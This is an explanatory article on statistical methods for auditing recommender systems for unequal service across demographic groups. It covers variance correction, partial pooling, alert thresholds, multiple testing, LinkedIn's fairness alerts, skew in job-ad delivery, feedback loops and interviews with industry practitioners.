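A platform with hundreds of groups will want a single measure of how unequal its service is, such as the gap between the best and worst rates. Such measures tend to be too high. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found this in all six it examined, several of which are built into widely used software.

Suppose the rental site has 100 groups with 500 independent impressions each, and every group has a true hide rate of exactly 1%. The expected count is five hides per group, but some groups would have more or fewer by chance. The highest measured rate would probably be above 2%, and the lowest would almost certainly be 0.2% or less. A manager who compared those two rates would see a tenfold difference between groups with the same true rate.

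For the variance of the rates across groups, Lum and colleagues show exactly how large the error is:

- expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

The auditor corrects for this by subtracting the last term. In the example, each group's standard error is about 0.44 points, and its square is about 0.20. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their variance is 0.25. Subtracting 0.20 leaves 0.05, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the auditor reports zero. With real logs, the standard errors should allow for clustering, or the correction will be too small.

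The error also distorts comparisons between attributes. If a site has 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the language groups will usually be smaller and their feedback rates noisier, so service may look more unequal by language than by age even when it is not.

Bootstrapping a summary requires a second correction because the original data contain chance variation and each random redraw adds about as much again. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model worked equally well, so the true variance between groups was zero. The bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained zero, with or without the single correction. When they subtracted roughly twice the chance variation, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time. They also applied the method to a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. On one measure, how well the model identified high earners, the uncorrected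 intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Partial pooling

An auditor can correct each group's rate as well as the summary. Partial pooling does this by moving each measured rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the group has less data. Suppose one group hid 12 of its 500 impressions, or 2.4%. The auditor adds a prior, which represents what is already known about groups in general. Here, the prior is equivalent to 2,000 imaginary impressions with a hide rate of 1%, or 20 hides.

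- pooled rate = (12 + 20) ÷ (500 + 2,000) = 1.28%

The size of the prior should reflect how much groups really differ, which the corrected variance measures. It is roughly *p* × (1 − *p*) divided by that variance. With an overall rate *p* of 1% and a standard deviation between groups of 0.22 percentage points, the prior is worth about 2,000 impressions. If groups differed more, the prior would be weaker and the pooled rate would stay closer to 2.4%.

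Researchers have applied such Bayesian methods to intersecting groups since at least *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018). Herlihy and colleagues tested several versions on their hospital data by comparing estimates from small samples with the results for all 74,000 admissions. Pooled estimates were much more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

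Their own method, structured regression, uses data from other groups more selectively. It estimates the rate for Hispanic women over 80 partly from the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It also allows each combination to have its own effect, but a penalty keeps that effect small unless the data support it. The resulting confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A rival method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

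Pooling can mask a real problem in a small group. *SureMap* (2024) notes that the fully pooled estimate, which gives every group the same rate, is biased unless the groups really are the same. Partial pooling is biased in the same way, but less. If the group with 12 hides truly hides 2.4% of its listings, the partially pooled estimate of 1.28% makes a serious problem look minor. An alert set at 1.5% would normally not trigger until the group had more than 1,100 impressions, and it would take longest to trigger for groups that are both small and unusual. The auditor should therefore publish the unpooled rate and the counts beside the pooled estimate. Pooling is useful for deciding which of many groups to look at first, but a low pooled estimate is a poor reason to dismiss a group's complaints.

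### Setting the threshold

Many fairness audits use one fixed threshold for every group. Ferrara and colleagues argue that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They repeatedly split criminal justice records at random, trained a model on one part and audited it on the other. For one small group, a threshold of ten percentage points indicated unfairness in roughly half the splits, so the result depended on how the data happened to be split. In a large group from a census dataset, the threshold missed a smaller gap that was statistically clear.

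Statistical significance alone is also a bad threshold, because a big platform has enough data to detect trivial gaps. When Mehrotra and colleagues compared pairs of Bing searches, their estimates of the probability that the older user was more satisfied had standard errors between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. An estimate of 52% would be at least five standard errors from 50%, yet the difference would still be small.

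An alert should therefore also require the gap to exceed a minimum size that matters in practice, which the platform sets by judgement before the audit. If the rental site decides that a gap in hide rates matters above 0.2 points, it can compare the whole confidence interval with that figure.

| Group | Users in group | Gap in hide rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with children | 2,000 | +0.5 points | 0.3 to 0.7 | Alert |
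| Women, compared with men | 26,000 | +0.1 points | 0.03 to 0.17 | Real but small |
| Minority households with children | 60 | +0.5 points | −0.7 to 1.7 | Unresolved |

The first and third groups have the same measured gap, but the site can confidently act on only one of them. The site also needs a threshold for the ratio when reactions are rare.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The score is 0.3 points for the households with children and zero for the minority households, whose interval includes zero. It is useful for ranking alerts because it is high only when a gap is both large and well supported. But averaging the scores across all groups would be misleading, because a platform with little data would score close to zero and look fair.

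Another proposal multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. This reduces false alarms from small groups, but Himmelreich and colleagues argue that it lowers the standard for the people who most need protection. If the limit is 0.01, the weighted gap for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the system fails everyone in that group and nobody else.

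According to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, LinkedIn uses a minimum standard by default for people who receive recommendations. As with a permitted gap, a small group's rate may be too uncertain to tell whether it meets the standard.

### Many groups and repeated checks

Testing many groups produces many false alarms. If a platform tests two rates for each of 1,000 groups at the 5% level, and no group has a real gap, it should expect about 100 alerts. Suppose instead that 20 of the groups really have a higher hide rate and the hide-rate test has 80% power. The test will find 16 of those groups and raise about 49 false alarms among the other 980, so about three in four alerts will be false.

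The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, a gap counts only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.0025% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm to at most 5%, but detecting a given gap takes about 3.3 times as much data. The interval for the gap for households with children would widen to between 0.06 and 0.94 points, which still excludes zero, but the site could no longer be sure that the gap exceeded 0.2 points.

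A milder remedy limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alerts that are false. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the results from the least to the most likely to be due to chance. It then finds the longest list whose last result has a probability below

- 5% × position in the list ÷ number of comparisons

With 2,000 comparisons, the fortieth result would need a probability below 0.1%. If it passed, the site would raise alerts for all 40 and expect about two or fewer to be false. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that, with enough data, this method works for yes-or-no outcomes even when the groups overlap, as "women" and "Black women" do. For an unlimited number of possible groups, it proposes using half the data to find suspicious groups and the other half to test them, because a group chosen for its high rate will look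 bad in the data used to choose it.

The site has a particular reason to check parents, women and racial minorities, and correcting for 1,000 combinations that an analyst also wants to explore should not weaken those few tests. The site can fix a short list of main comparisons in advance and control the false discovery rate separately for the exploratory ones.

Repeated checks also raise the risk of false alarms. If two groups have no real difference, a site that tests them at the 5% level every week, using only that week's data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5%. Requiring a significant gap in the same direction two weeks running would cut the yearly risk to about 6% if the weeks were independent. The true figure would be higher, because many of the same users return each week. The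 rule also delays real alerts, and a test with 80% power in each week would detect a real gap in both weeks only 64% of the time. A platform could use weekly checks to catch sudden failures after a launch, and a quarterly audit on a fixed date to find smaller gaps.

### The cost of missed and false alarms

The right threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. An investigation is worthwhile if

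- probability of a real problem × cost of missing it > probability of a false alarm × cost of investigating

If missing a real problem is nine times as bad as investigating needlessly, the platform should investigate whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 10%. This would often mean acting on evidence that is not statistically significant. A housing or job site should set a more sensitive alert than a music service, because a missed problem is likely to do its users more harm.

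A false alarm takes up some staff time if it only starts an investigation, but it can do much more harm if a team changes the recommender without investigating first. Lum and colleagues warn that correcting a disparity that does not exist can make a model worse for every group. Too many false alarms can also lead staff to ignore valid alerts. But a company that considers only its own costs may set its thresholds too high, because it pays for the investigations while users bear most of the harm from problems it misses.

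### LinkedIn's alerts for experiments

LinkedIn has built an alerting system of this kind for A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with the rest. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes the company's earlier work, which measured whether each experiment increased inequality among users. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) extended the approach to named groups such as women and men. LinkedIn was running hundreds of tests a day, too many for staff to examine each one by group.

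The system uses a statistic called deviation from equal representation (DER). For two groups, it simplifies to

- DER = (difference between the groups' averages ÷ sum of their averages)²

DER is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if only one group has any activity. An alert depends on how much DER changes between the old and new versions. In the rental site's earlier test of a new ranking model, saves per 100 impressions fell from 6.0 to 4.0 for parents and rose from 10.0 to 10.5 for other users, so DER would rise from 0.06 to 0.20.

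Friedberg and colleagues chose the strict Bonferroni correction because product teams had to trust the alerts. They tested the system on simulated batches of 1,000 experiments, 5% of which affected the two groups differently. It raised no false alarms and found 74% of the real differences, including 85% of those that were at least 1% of the average. Simply comparing how much each group gained had a false discovery rate of 81%, even with the same correction. The quick formula for DER's variance was less reliable in smaller experiments. With 40,000 members, its estimates differed from those of slower methods such as the bootstrap by a factor of up to 2.5.

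In 2021, the system raised an alert about a programme of over 100 experiments meant to make LinkedIn more useful to its members. The company had kept 2% of members out of the programme for comparison. Between 22 October and 7 November, the programme increased views of jobs and pages overall but widened the gap between women and men. A follow-up search found the clearest difference among members who had not used the site recently. In this group, men responded more and women visited less. By January 2022, after further changes, the gender effect had faded, although the estimates were still slightly negative.

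Friedberg and colleagues say differences in behaviour might explain the pattern. Views and visits also measure engagement rather than satisfaction, and the system compared only men and women because LinkedIn lacked data on other genders.

### When there is no alert

Suppose the true hide rate among the 60 minority households is 50% higher than among households without children. With a standard error of 0.6 points, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the gap about one time in eight. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, their hide rate would have to be about 3.5%, against 1.0% for the comparison group. The absence of an alert is therefore almost no evidence that the site serves both groups equally well.

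Herlihy and colleagues examined how often their model failed to identify hospital patients who would soon be readmitted. They detected no variation between groups, but the confidence intervals were very wide, and they concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model performed equally well for all of them.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe the choice as a question of the burden of proof. Their "optimist" assumes a system meets the required standard until the data show otherwise, while their "pessimist" assumes it falls short until the data show that every group meets the standard. Suppose the rental site allows a hide rate of no more than 2%. The 90% interval for the 60 households runs from about 0.5% to 2.5%, so only the optimist would pass the site. For all 2,000 households with children, the interval is 1.3% to 1.7%, and both would pass it.

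In theory, the optimist's rule rewards platforms for not collecting data, because a platform with no data on a group can never fail it. When Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing shares of public datasets, the optimist's score usually rose, because the models improved with more data. A platform that collects labels only for an audit would not get that benefit. The pessimist's rule encourages data collection, but it can fail a good service because a group is small, and it puts pressure on people to disclose sensitive information.

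A feedback-rate audit can list such groups as unresolved instead of declaring either result. For each one, the platform should publish the number of users and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected. Readers who know that the audit would probably have missed any hide rate below 3.5% will not mistake the missing alert for a good result. The platform can then survey those households or interview some, since even a few conversations about unsuitable listings may be more useful than another year of counting hides.

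## Which harms do feedback rates miss?

Even with plenty of data, a feedback-rate audit may find no gap between two groups that a recommender treats very differently. Users react only to what they see, and only while they keep using the product. The rates also leave out the people whose profiles, homes or services the platform recommends.

### Opportunities that never appear

Suppose a job site recommends vacancies in two pay bands to women and men with the same qualifications. Both groups apply for 5% of the jobs they see in each band.

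| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Jobs shown that pay $40,000 | 800 | 500 |
| Jobs shown that pay $70,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Average pay of jobs shown | $46,000 | $55,000 |
| Applications | 50 | 50 |
| Positive feedback rate | 5% | 5% |
| Applications for $70,000 jobs | 10 | 25 |

The feedback gap is zero, although men apply for two and a half times as many of the better-paid jobs. Comparing the groups within each pay band doesn't help, because the rates are equal there too. A job that the site withholds from a woman creates no impression, so it affects neither the numerator nor the denominator of her group's rate. To find the problem, the auditor has to compare the pay of the jobs that the site shows to similarly qualified women and men.

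Most of the evidence that platforms distribute job opportunities unequally comes from advertising, where outsiders can buy ads and see who receives them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a 2015 experiment in which Google accounts registered as female saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs than accounts registered as male. The experiment could not separate the effect of Google's algorithm from the effects of advertisers' choices and competition among advertisers.

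In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) isolated the platform's effect on who sees an ad by placing hundreds of ads on Facebook. They gave ads for different jobs the same target audience and asked Facebook to aim for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. The audience for the same ad also changed with its budget, from over 55% men when the budget was very low to under 45% when it was high, because advertisers compete harder for some users than for others.

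In one test, the researchers made stereotypically male and female ad pictures over 98% transparent, so people saw only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads to significantly different audiences. Viewers could not have caused this by reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would find them relevant. Much of the skew can therefore arise before anybody reacts to an ad.

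Equal click rates would not rule out such a skew. A system that selects users who are likely to click might show a lumber job to many men and to the few women who resemble past applicants. Those women may click as often as the men, while other women who would have applied never see the job.

Facebook could still argue that it was showing each job ad to the people best qualified for the job, which US law may permit. Imana and colleagues tested this by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ by gender. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where most are women. They ran both ads at the same time and targeted a gender-balanced audience, so differences in qualifications could not explain a difference in who saw them. Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed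 by gender. The researchers did not detect a skew on LinkedIn, but this does not show that none existed.

These audits describe Facebook and LinkedIn as they were several years ago and cover only the ads that the researchers bought. Later findings suggest that the problem continued. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2024 audit that found bias in Meta's delivery of education ads. In the case described in the first section, the Dutch human rights institute has since found gender discrimination in Meta's delivery of job ads.

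### Stereotypes that users like

A recommender can also narrow people's options in a way that they welcome. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, built two systems that suggest college majors, using the likes and declared majors of 16,619 Facebook users. The gender-aware system based its suggestions on the choices of people of the same gender. The debiased system learned from everyone and tried to remove gender from each user's profile, which it stored as a list of numbers, or vector:

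- debiased profile = *p* − (*p* · *v*) × *v*

Here *p* is the user's profile and *v* is a vector of length 1 that points from the average man's profile towards the average woman's. The subtraction removes the part of the profile that lies in that direction.

The researchers randomly assigned most of their 202 students to one of the systems and showed each student three majors. Among the majors it suggested most often, the gender-aware system recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. The debiased system recommended computer science to women and men about equally often. A major scored 1 if the student would consider it, 0.5 if the student was unsure and 0 otherwise. The gender-aware system averaged 0.372 and the debiased one 0.279, a statistically significant difference, so a platform that chose between them by positive feedback would launch the gender-aware system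 despite its stereotyped recommendations.

The aversion to majors associated with the other gender came mainly from men. They gave an average score of 0.467 to majors they thought men dominated and 0.145 to those they thought women dominated, while women's scores differed little. Yet few participants expressed any bias when the researchers asked about it directly.

The experiment has weaknesses. The debiased system also dropped a term that favours popular majors, so students may have rejected some of its suggestions because they were obscure. Both systems were very poor at predicting the majors that Facebook users had declared, scoring below 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a better debiased system might have been more popular. But Yan and colleagues cite the experiment's result alongside a 2025 user study by Krause, Göritz and Gratz, and conclude that users often prefer gender-biased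 recommendations even when they know about the bias.

Researchers disagree about what such preferences justify. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) treats differences in recommendations as fair if they reflect what users prefer. On this view, removing stereotyped recommendations that people like makes the service worse for them. Yan and colleagues note that debiasing may also hurt the people whose content a platform recommends, by exposing them to harassment from users outside their intended audience.

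Wang and colleagues reply that the preferences partly come from social bias. Even an unprejudiced man might avoid a field dominated by women because he expects to face discrimination there. They propose nudging users to consider the debiased suggestions. In a follow-up survey of 20 participants, the most popular approach was explaining how the system handles fairness, which participants rated 4.20 out of 5 for making people more likely to accept a suggestion. Success stories about people of the same gender scored 3.30, and one participant objected that they make those people look like exceptions.

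The argument for respecting preferences is strongest when they are the user's own. If a man is shown nursing and rejects it, the system can reasonably stop suggesting it to him. The gender-aware system instead used other men's choices to decide what he would see. A platform could learn from each user's reactions without treating the average reaction of that user's gender as a personal preference. It would still have to show everyone a broad enough selection at the start for those reactions to be informative.

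### Dissatisfied users who leave

Feedback rates can improve because the unhappiest users have gone. Suppose half of the rental site's 2,000 households with children hide 0.5% of their listings and the other half hide 2.5%. If all of them see the same number of listings, the group's hide rate is 1.5%, compared with 1.0% for households without children. Over the next few months, 667 of the 1,000 dissatisfied households leave:

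- new hide rate = (1,000 × 0.5% + 333 × 2.5%) ÷ 1,333 = 1.0%

The gap has closed, but the recommendations haven't improved for anyone. The distortion can begin before dissatisfied households leave, because if they visit less often, they count for less in an impression-weighted rate. A user-weighted rate limits this effect as long as they still visit.

To detect this, the auditor can follow a fixed set of users, such as everyone who joined in January, and report how many in each group are still active alongside their feedback rates. On a rental site, though, many people leave because they have found a home. The site could ask departing users why they are leaving, or check whether they had contacted a landlord shortly before. If parents more often left without contacting a landlord, the improved hide rate would be poor evidence of better service.

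### Models that learn from their own recommendations

Retraining can make an existing difference worse. In the job example, women made 40 applications for lower-paid jobs and 10 for better-paid ones. A model trained on those counts, without correcting for how often the site showed each kind of job, would estimate that women were four times as interested in the lower-paid jobs. If the site then ranked jobs for women by that estimate, they would see even fewer of the better-paid ones. Women could still apply for 5% of the jobs they saw, both before and after retraining.

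Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated repeated retraining with a million film ratings, about three quarters of them from men. They ran three recommendation methods for 20 rounds. In each round, the program

1. trained a model on the current ratings and recommended films to every user
2. picked films for the user to watch, with a higher chance for films nearer the top of the list
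3. estimated the rating the user would give and added it to the data for the next round.

With all three methods, retraining concentrated the recommendations more and more on popular films. The mix of genres moved further from its starting point in women's profiles than in men's. But the recorded difference between the two groups shrank, mainly because women's profiles moved towards the overall average, which men's ratings dominated.

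An auditor who compared how often women and men accepted recommendations would have missed this. The simulated users chose films by their position in the list, regardless of gender, so the acceptance rates would have been about equal by design. For the same reason, the simulation cannot show whether real women would have become dissatisfied. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the profiles changed even though people's actual tastes may not have, which could make the system's estimate of what women wanted less accurate.

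Newer studies have found different outcomes. Behzad and colleagues cite 2025 research in which predictive models that had met a fairness standard became less fair as they evolved, and 2024 research in which differences in visibility on social networks tended to shrink. They also describe simulations of systems that suggest new contacts, in which measures to equalize exposure increased the larger group's advantage over time.

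Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, use a mathematical model to show how unfair ratings of service providers, such as drivers or people who rent out rooms, can persist. Customers sometimes rate good service from a marginalised provider as bad. The platform favours highly rated providers in its search results, so a provider with an unfair rating gets fewer bookings and has fewer chances to replace it. In the model, promoting highly rated providers improved customers' experience but reduced demand for marginalised providers. Reserving some places in the search results for well-rated marginalised providers greatly reduced the unfairness and had little effect on customers. This helped even when the platform was moderately uncertain about how biased the ratings were. These results show what could happen under the model's assumptions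 but don't measure how often it happens.

### Would a user prefer someone else's recommendations?

Do and colleagues propose a test called envy-freeness, which economists originally developed for dividing goods fairly. A recommender passes if no user would be more satisfied with the recommendations that the system gives to someone else. For every pair of users *m* and *n*, it requires

- *m*'s satisfaction with *n*'s recommendations ≤ *m*'s satisfaction with *m*'s own recommendations + *ε*

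where *ε* is a small margin. Suppose Ana saves 6% of her own recommendations and would save 9% of Ben's. With a margin of one percentage point, Ana envies Ben. It makes no difference how many Ben saves, because the test never compares one person's satisfaction with another's. Ana's habits of pressing buttons affect both of her figures, so they are much less of a problem than in a comparison between groups.

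The test also avoids the drawback of requiring equal satisfaction, which is that a platform can comply by making some people's recommendations worse. In simulations using data from the music service Last.fm, Do and colleagues penalised differences in satisfaction between users. Total satisfaction fell by 10%, and 61% of users would have clearly preferred somebody else's recommendations. Giving each user their best recommendations produced no envy. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also found that constraints meant to make decisions fairer sometimes left some subgroups significantly worse off.

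Ordinary logs cannot settle whether Ana would prefer Ben's recommendations, because she has not seen most of them. The auditor needs an experiment, which Do and colleagues design as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler deciding which slot machines to try. In this audit, the "machines" are the recommendations meant for different users:

1. The auditor chooses a user to test and a random sample of other users.
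2. At each visit, the system shows the first user either a normal recommendation or one that it would have given to somebody in the sample.
3. The system records the reaction and updates a confidence interval for the user's satisfaction with each source of recommendations.
4. It drops a source once that source is clearly no better than the user's own recommendations by more than the margin.
5. The test ends with a finding of envy if some source is clearly better, and with a finding of no envy once it has dropped them all.

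To protect the user, the auditor also limits how much average satisfaction may fall during the audit, and the system returns to normal recommendations whenever another experiment might exceed that limit. If the user envies someone, the audit can improve the service by showing the user better recommendations.

Checking every pair of users would be impossible on a large platform, so the researchers propose a weaker guarantee. In their experiments, 41 users each tried the recommendations of 75 others. If none of the 41 showed envy, the auditor could be 95% confident that at least 90% of all users preferred the recommendations of no more than a tenth of other users to their own by more than the margin. These numbers stay the same however many users the platform has.

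Each of those 41 people may still have to react to many recommendations. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, distinguishing a save rate of 6% from one of 7% takes about 9,500 impressions of each kind, but a household on the rental site sees only 20 listings. The method therefore suits music or short videos better than homes. Do and colleagues tested it only on simulated preferences and assumed that neither tastes nor recommendations changed during the audit. The method also requires access to the platform's systems, and showing people each other's recommendations could reveal private interests.

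A job site could reduce the data needed by testing groups. For example, it could randomly give half of its female users the vacancies it would have shown to men with the same qualifications. This would be a looser test than Do and colleagues' definition, which they have extended only to groups whose members have similar preferences and receive similar recommendations. In the invented example, women apply for 5% of jobs in either pay band, so their application rate would be the same with either set of vacancies. The site would have to take pay into account when measuring satisfaction, or show women both lists and ask which they prefer.

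A recommender can pass the test and still be bad. The simplest version of Do and colleagues' model gave everyone the same popular items, so no user envied another's recommendations. Stereotyped suggestions that users prefer would also pass.

### Satisfied recruiters and overlooked candidates

Envy-freeness and feedback rates both concern the people who receive recommendations. Behzad and colleagues' audit of LinkedIn's Talent Search shows why the provider side, here the candidates, needs its own measurements. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. For the more specific searches, they had nearly complete lists of matching candidates, so they could compare women's share of the top places with their share of the full list.

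In nearly all of these searches, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, which make up the first page. The shortfall had almost disappeared by about the hundredth place. The researchers also used a measure that LinkedIn had published:

- skew = ln(group's share of the first *k* places ÷ group's share of the whole list)

If women make up 40% of the list but fill 8 of the first 25 places, or 32%, their skew is ln(0.32 ÷ 0.40) = −0.22. A proportional ranking has a skew of zero. LinkedIn reported in 2019 that, after it began adjusting its rankings, the worse-off gender had an average skew of −0.011 in the first 100 places, equivalent to 99% of its proportional share. Behzad and colleagues found significantly worse results at the end of each of the first four pages. A ranking cannot match the proportions exactly in its first few places, but the shortfall for women remained after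 the researchers allowed for this.

They also repeated many searches over five days to see who kept their place. Women who ranked in the top 25 or 50 on the first day were about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of that group on later days. A recruiter who returned to a search during the week would therefore be less likely to find the same women near the top than the same men.

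These results don't prove that LinkedIn ranked women below equally suitable men. LinkedIn's scores also reflect how likely a candidate is to respond to a recruiter, and the researchers could not see those estimates or tell whether someone had disappeared because of a new job. They inferred gender from first names, and the inferences matched their manual labels 95% of the time. For race, they matched only 72% of the time even with two broad categories, so the findings on gender are more reliable. The researchers also used a cheaper version of the product that shows only part of LinkedIn's network, and their searches may differ from those of real recruiters.

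A recruiter who finds enough good candidates on the first page has no reason to complain that women appear on the third, though the audit did not measure recruiters' satisfaction. LinkedIn also uses recruiters' interactions with profiles to adjust later results, so candidates near the top have more chances to benefit from a favourable reaction. An internal auditor could measure candidates' exposure from the same log of impressions.

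## Who runs such audits, and what gaps have been found?

Companies run most of these audits on their own recommenders and publish few of the results. LinkedIn has explained its methods in unusual detail, and interviews with engineers and researchers give some idea of what other companies do. Academics have found gaps between age groups and between genders using public data on what people watched and listened to. Very little of the evidence covers race, and even less covers family status.

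### LinkedIn's standard for viewers

In 2020, LinkedIn said it would check whether changes it tested on its site encouraged more engagement from men than from women (Fortune, 2020). It was also applying the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to figures such as the number of job listings each user received. The index compares individuals, so it needs no group labels. This was useful to LinkedIn, which said it had no data on many protected attributes, such as ethnicity and religion.

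MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that LinkedIn had found a problem in its job recommendations. The algorithms did not use a member's name, age, gender or race, but they learned from behaviour. Men were more likely to apply for jobs that asked for more experience than they had, while women tended to apply only when their qualifications matched. As a result, the site could recommend more senior jobs to men than to equally qualified women. Comparing application rates might not have revealed this, as in the earlier example of jobs in two pay bands.

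LinkedIn published its general framework in 2023. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues require predictive parity where a system hands out scarce opportunities, such as places in a recruiter's search results. For members viewing job recommendations, feed posts or suggested connections, they require a "standard quality of service". LinkedIn measures the model's performance and the product's results for each group, then compares each figure with an absolute minimum.

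A recommender can pass a model measure for a group and still fail a product measure. Suppose a model accurately predicts that women will apply for 2% of the jobs it recommends to them. The model performs well, but if the site's minimum application rate is 3%, the product fails, and someone has to find out why so few of the recommendations interest women. A feedback rate could serve as the product measure here. LinkedIn's definition does not specify which measures to use or where to set the minimum, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the standard is.

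It is also debatable whether this standard should apply to job recommendations. LinkedIn can show the same vacancy to any number of members, which may be why it does not treat these recommendations as scarce. But an employer usually hires only one person for a vacancy, and someone who never sees it can't compete for it.

The framework's only case study, of a tool that suggests profiles to view, reported no gap between female and male viewers, on the grounds that the model uses no information about the viewer. This reasoning is weak because the shares of women and men among the tool's viewers differed by 29 percentage points, and a model that learned from their clicks may suit the larger group better even without using information about the viewer.

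LinkedIn does not appear to have replaced the framework since 2023, but it has extended its measurements to race. In 2026, it used the same approach to test ranking quality for viewers.

### What companies disclose

LinkedIn also says it checks its feed for differences between groups. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, on a test of whether the feed is systematically worse for one demographic group, for example because women see more irrelevant items. Such a test is very close to comparing negative feedback rates. In TechCrunch's *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*, the company says it uses demographic data only for testing, including to check whether the experience of scrolling the feed is "consistent across audiences".

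LinkedIn was responding to users who had changed the gender on their profiles to test whether their posts would reach more people. They were complaining about how the platform treats providers, the people who post, and LinkedIn denied that their experiment could show bias against women. The public can usefully learn from LinkedIn's statements about viewers that a test exists, but those statements are not evidence of what the test found.

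Published results from live systems are rare. The main examples, the 2017 Bing audit and LinkedIn's paper on alerts for experiments, were one-off studies, so the public can't use them to follow a company's feedback gaps from year to year.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their risk assessments and independent audit reports. These documents could include comparisons between groups, but platforms may remove confidential information before publication. A platform could therefore compare women's and men's feedback rates and comply with the Act without publishing the results.

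Companies have reasons to be careful. Some of the engineers in the study by Yan and colleagues worried about accidentally revealing confidential information, so the researchers offered to take notes instead of recording them. A participant in another study said that even asking users about fairness was too great a public relations risk, particularly if the questions concerned an unreleased feature.

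### Interviews with engineers

*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* draws on interviews with 11 practitioners, conducted over three weeks in 2022. An earlier version of the results appeared in *Fairness Practices in Industry* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

The participants described similar ways of working. An engineer starts with a list of biases that the data might contain, usually based on experience with similar data, and writes checks for them. The engineer adds more checks while building the model. Once real users are trying it, the company's fairness team sends comments, other teams and users report problems, and the engineer searches the new data for anything unusual. Like a feedback-rate audit, this last stage uses real users' reactions, but it relies more on an engineer's hunches than on a fixed comparison between groups.

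Engineers mostly wrote their own measures, and a typical project produced about five new ones. About half of the engineers found it hard to reuse measures from earlier projects, because their colleagues had documented the code but not the reasoning behind it. If every team defines unfairness differently, a company can't easily tell whether a gap is shrinking or whether one product serves a group worse than another product does.

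Yan and colleagues also found practical obstacles to comparing groups. One engineer had thousands of groups to consider, which made it nearly impossible to treat them all alike. Another said the training data became too sparse when the team divided it among so many groups.

Missing demographic labels are an even more basic problem. Seven of the 11 said they did not have access to sensitive information such as race, gender and employment. An engineer in that position may have a complete log of impressions and reactions but cannot calculate a feedback rate for women or for Black users. A central team would have to calculate it, as at LinkedIn.

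Participants also had to fit fairness around their other work. Nine spent about 5% of their time on it, or two hours in a 40-hour week, and the other two spent up to 10%. Seven thought that more time would help but did not feel strongly about getting it, and two thought they should spend much more. The engineers took turns on call in case a model failed, but they did not treat unfairness as that sort of emergency. Most could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's comments.

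Interviews with 11 people can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited through social media, emails and personal referrals, and people who care about fairness were probably more likely to agree. They also interviewed nobody from the companies' fairness, legal or data teams, the people most likely to hold group labels. Some of the seven companies may therefore have compared groups regularly without the engineers knowing the details. The interviews are also four years old.

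### What fairness experts say

For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts, eleven working in industry and ten in universities, about how companies evaluate fairness. Google lists the paper among its research publications, but Smith led the study at the University of Colorado and did not limit it to Google. Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), gives the full account.

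They agreed with the engineers about missing labels, and two had worked in industry without the demographic data needed to compare groups. One alternative was to measure inequality across the whole platform, for example with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount of something and approaches one when a single person has it all. This is a poor substitute for measuring a feedback gap between groups. If a tenth of a rental site's users got very bad recommendations, the Gini coefficient would be the same whether those users were all parents or a random mixture of people.

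Another expert's team used test accounts to imitate people it could not easily recruit, such as a nurse in Bangladesh. The team could see what the system recommended to these accounts, but the accounts had no opinions, so this method can't produce a meaningful feedback rate. Teams also learned of problems from social media posts and customer service. One participant called this "retroactive" because the company hears about a problem only after a user has had a bad experience.

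Smith describes how business priorities affect the choice of groups. One company had a standard list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics but lacked the time to test every feature against all of them. Another participant suggested that a music service might compare large and small producers, or different genres, because these matter more to its business than race or gender. Smith points out that such categories can still reflect social inequality. For example, a small producer may have less money for equipment and marketing.

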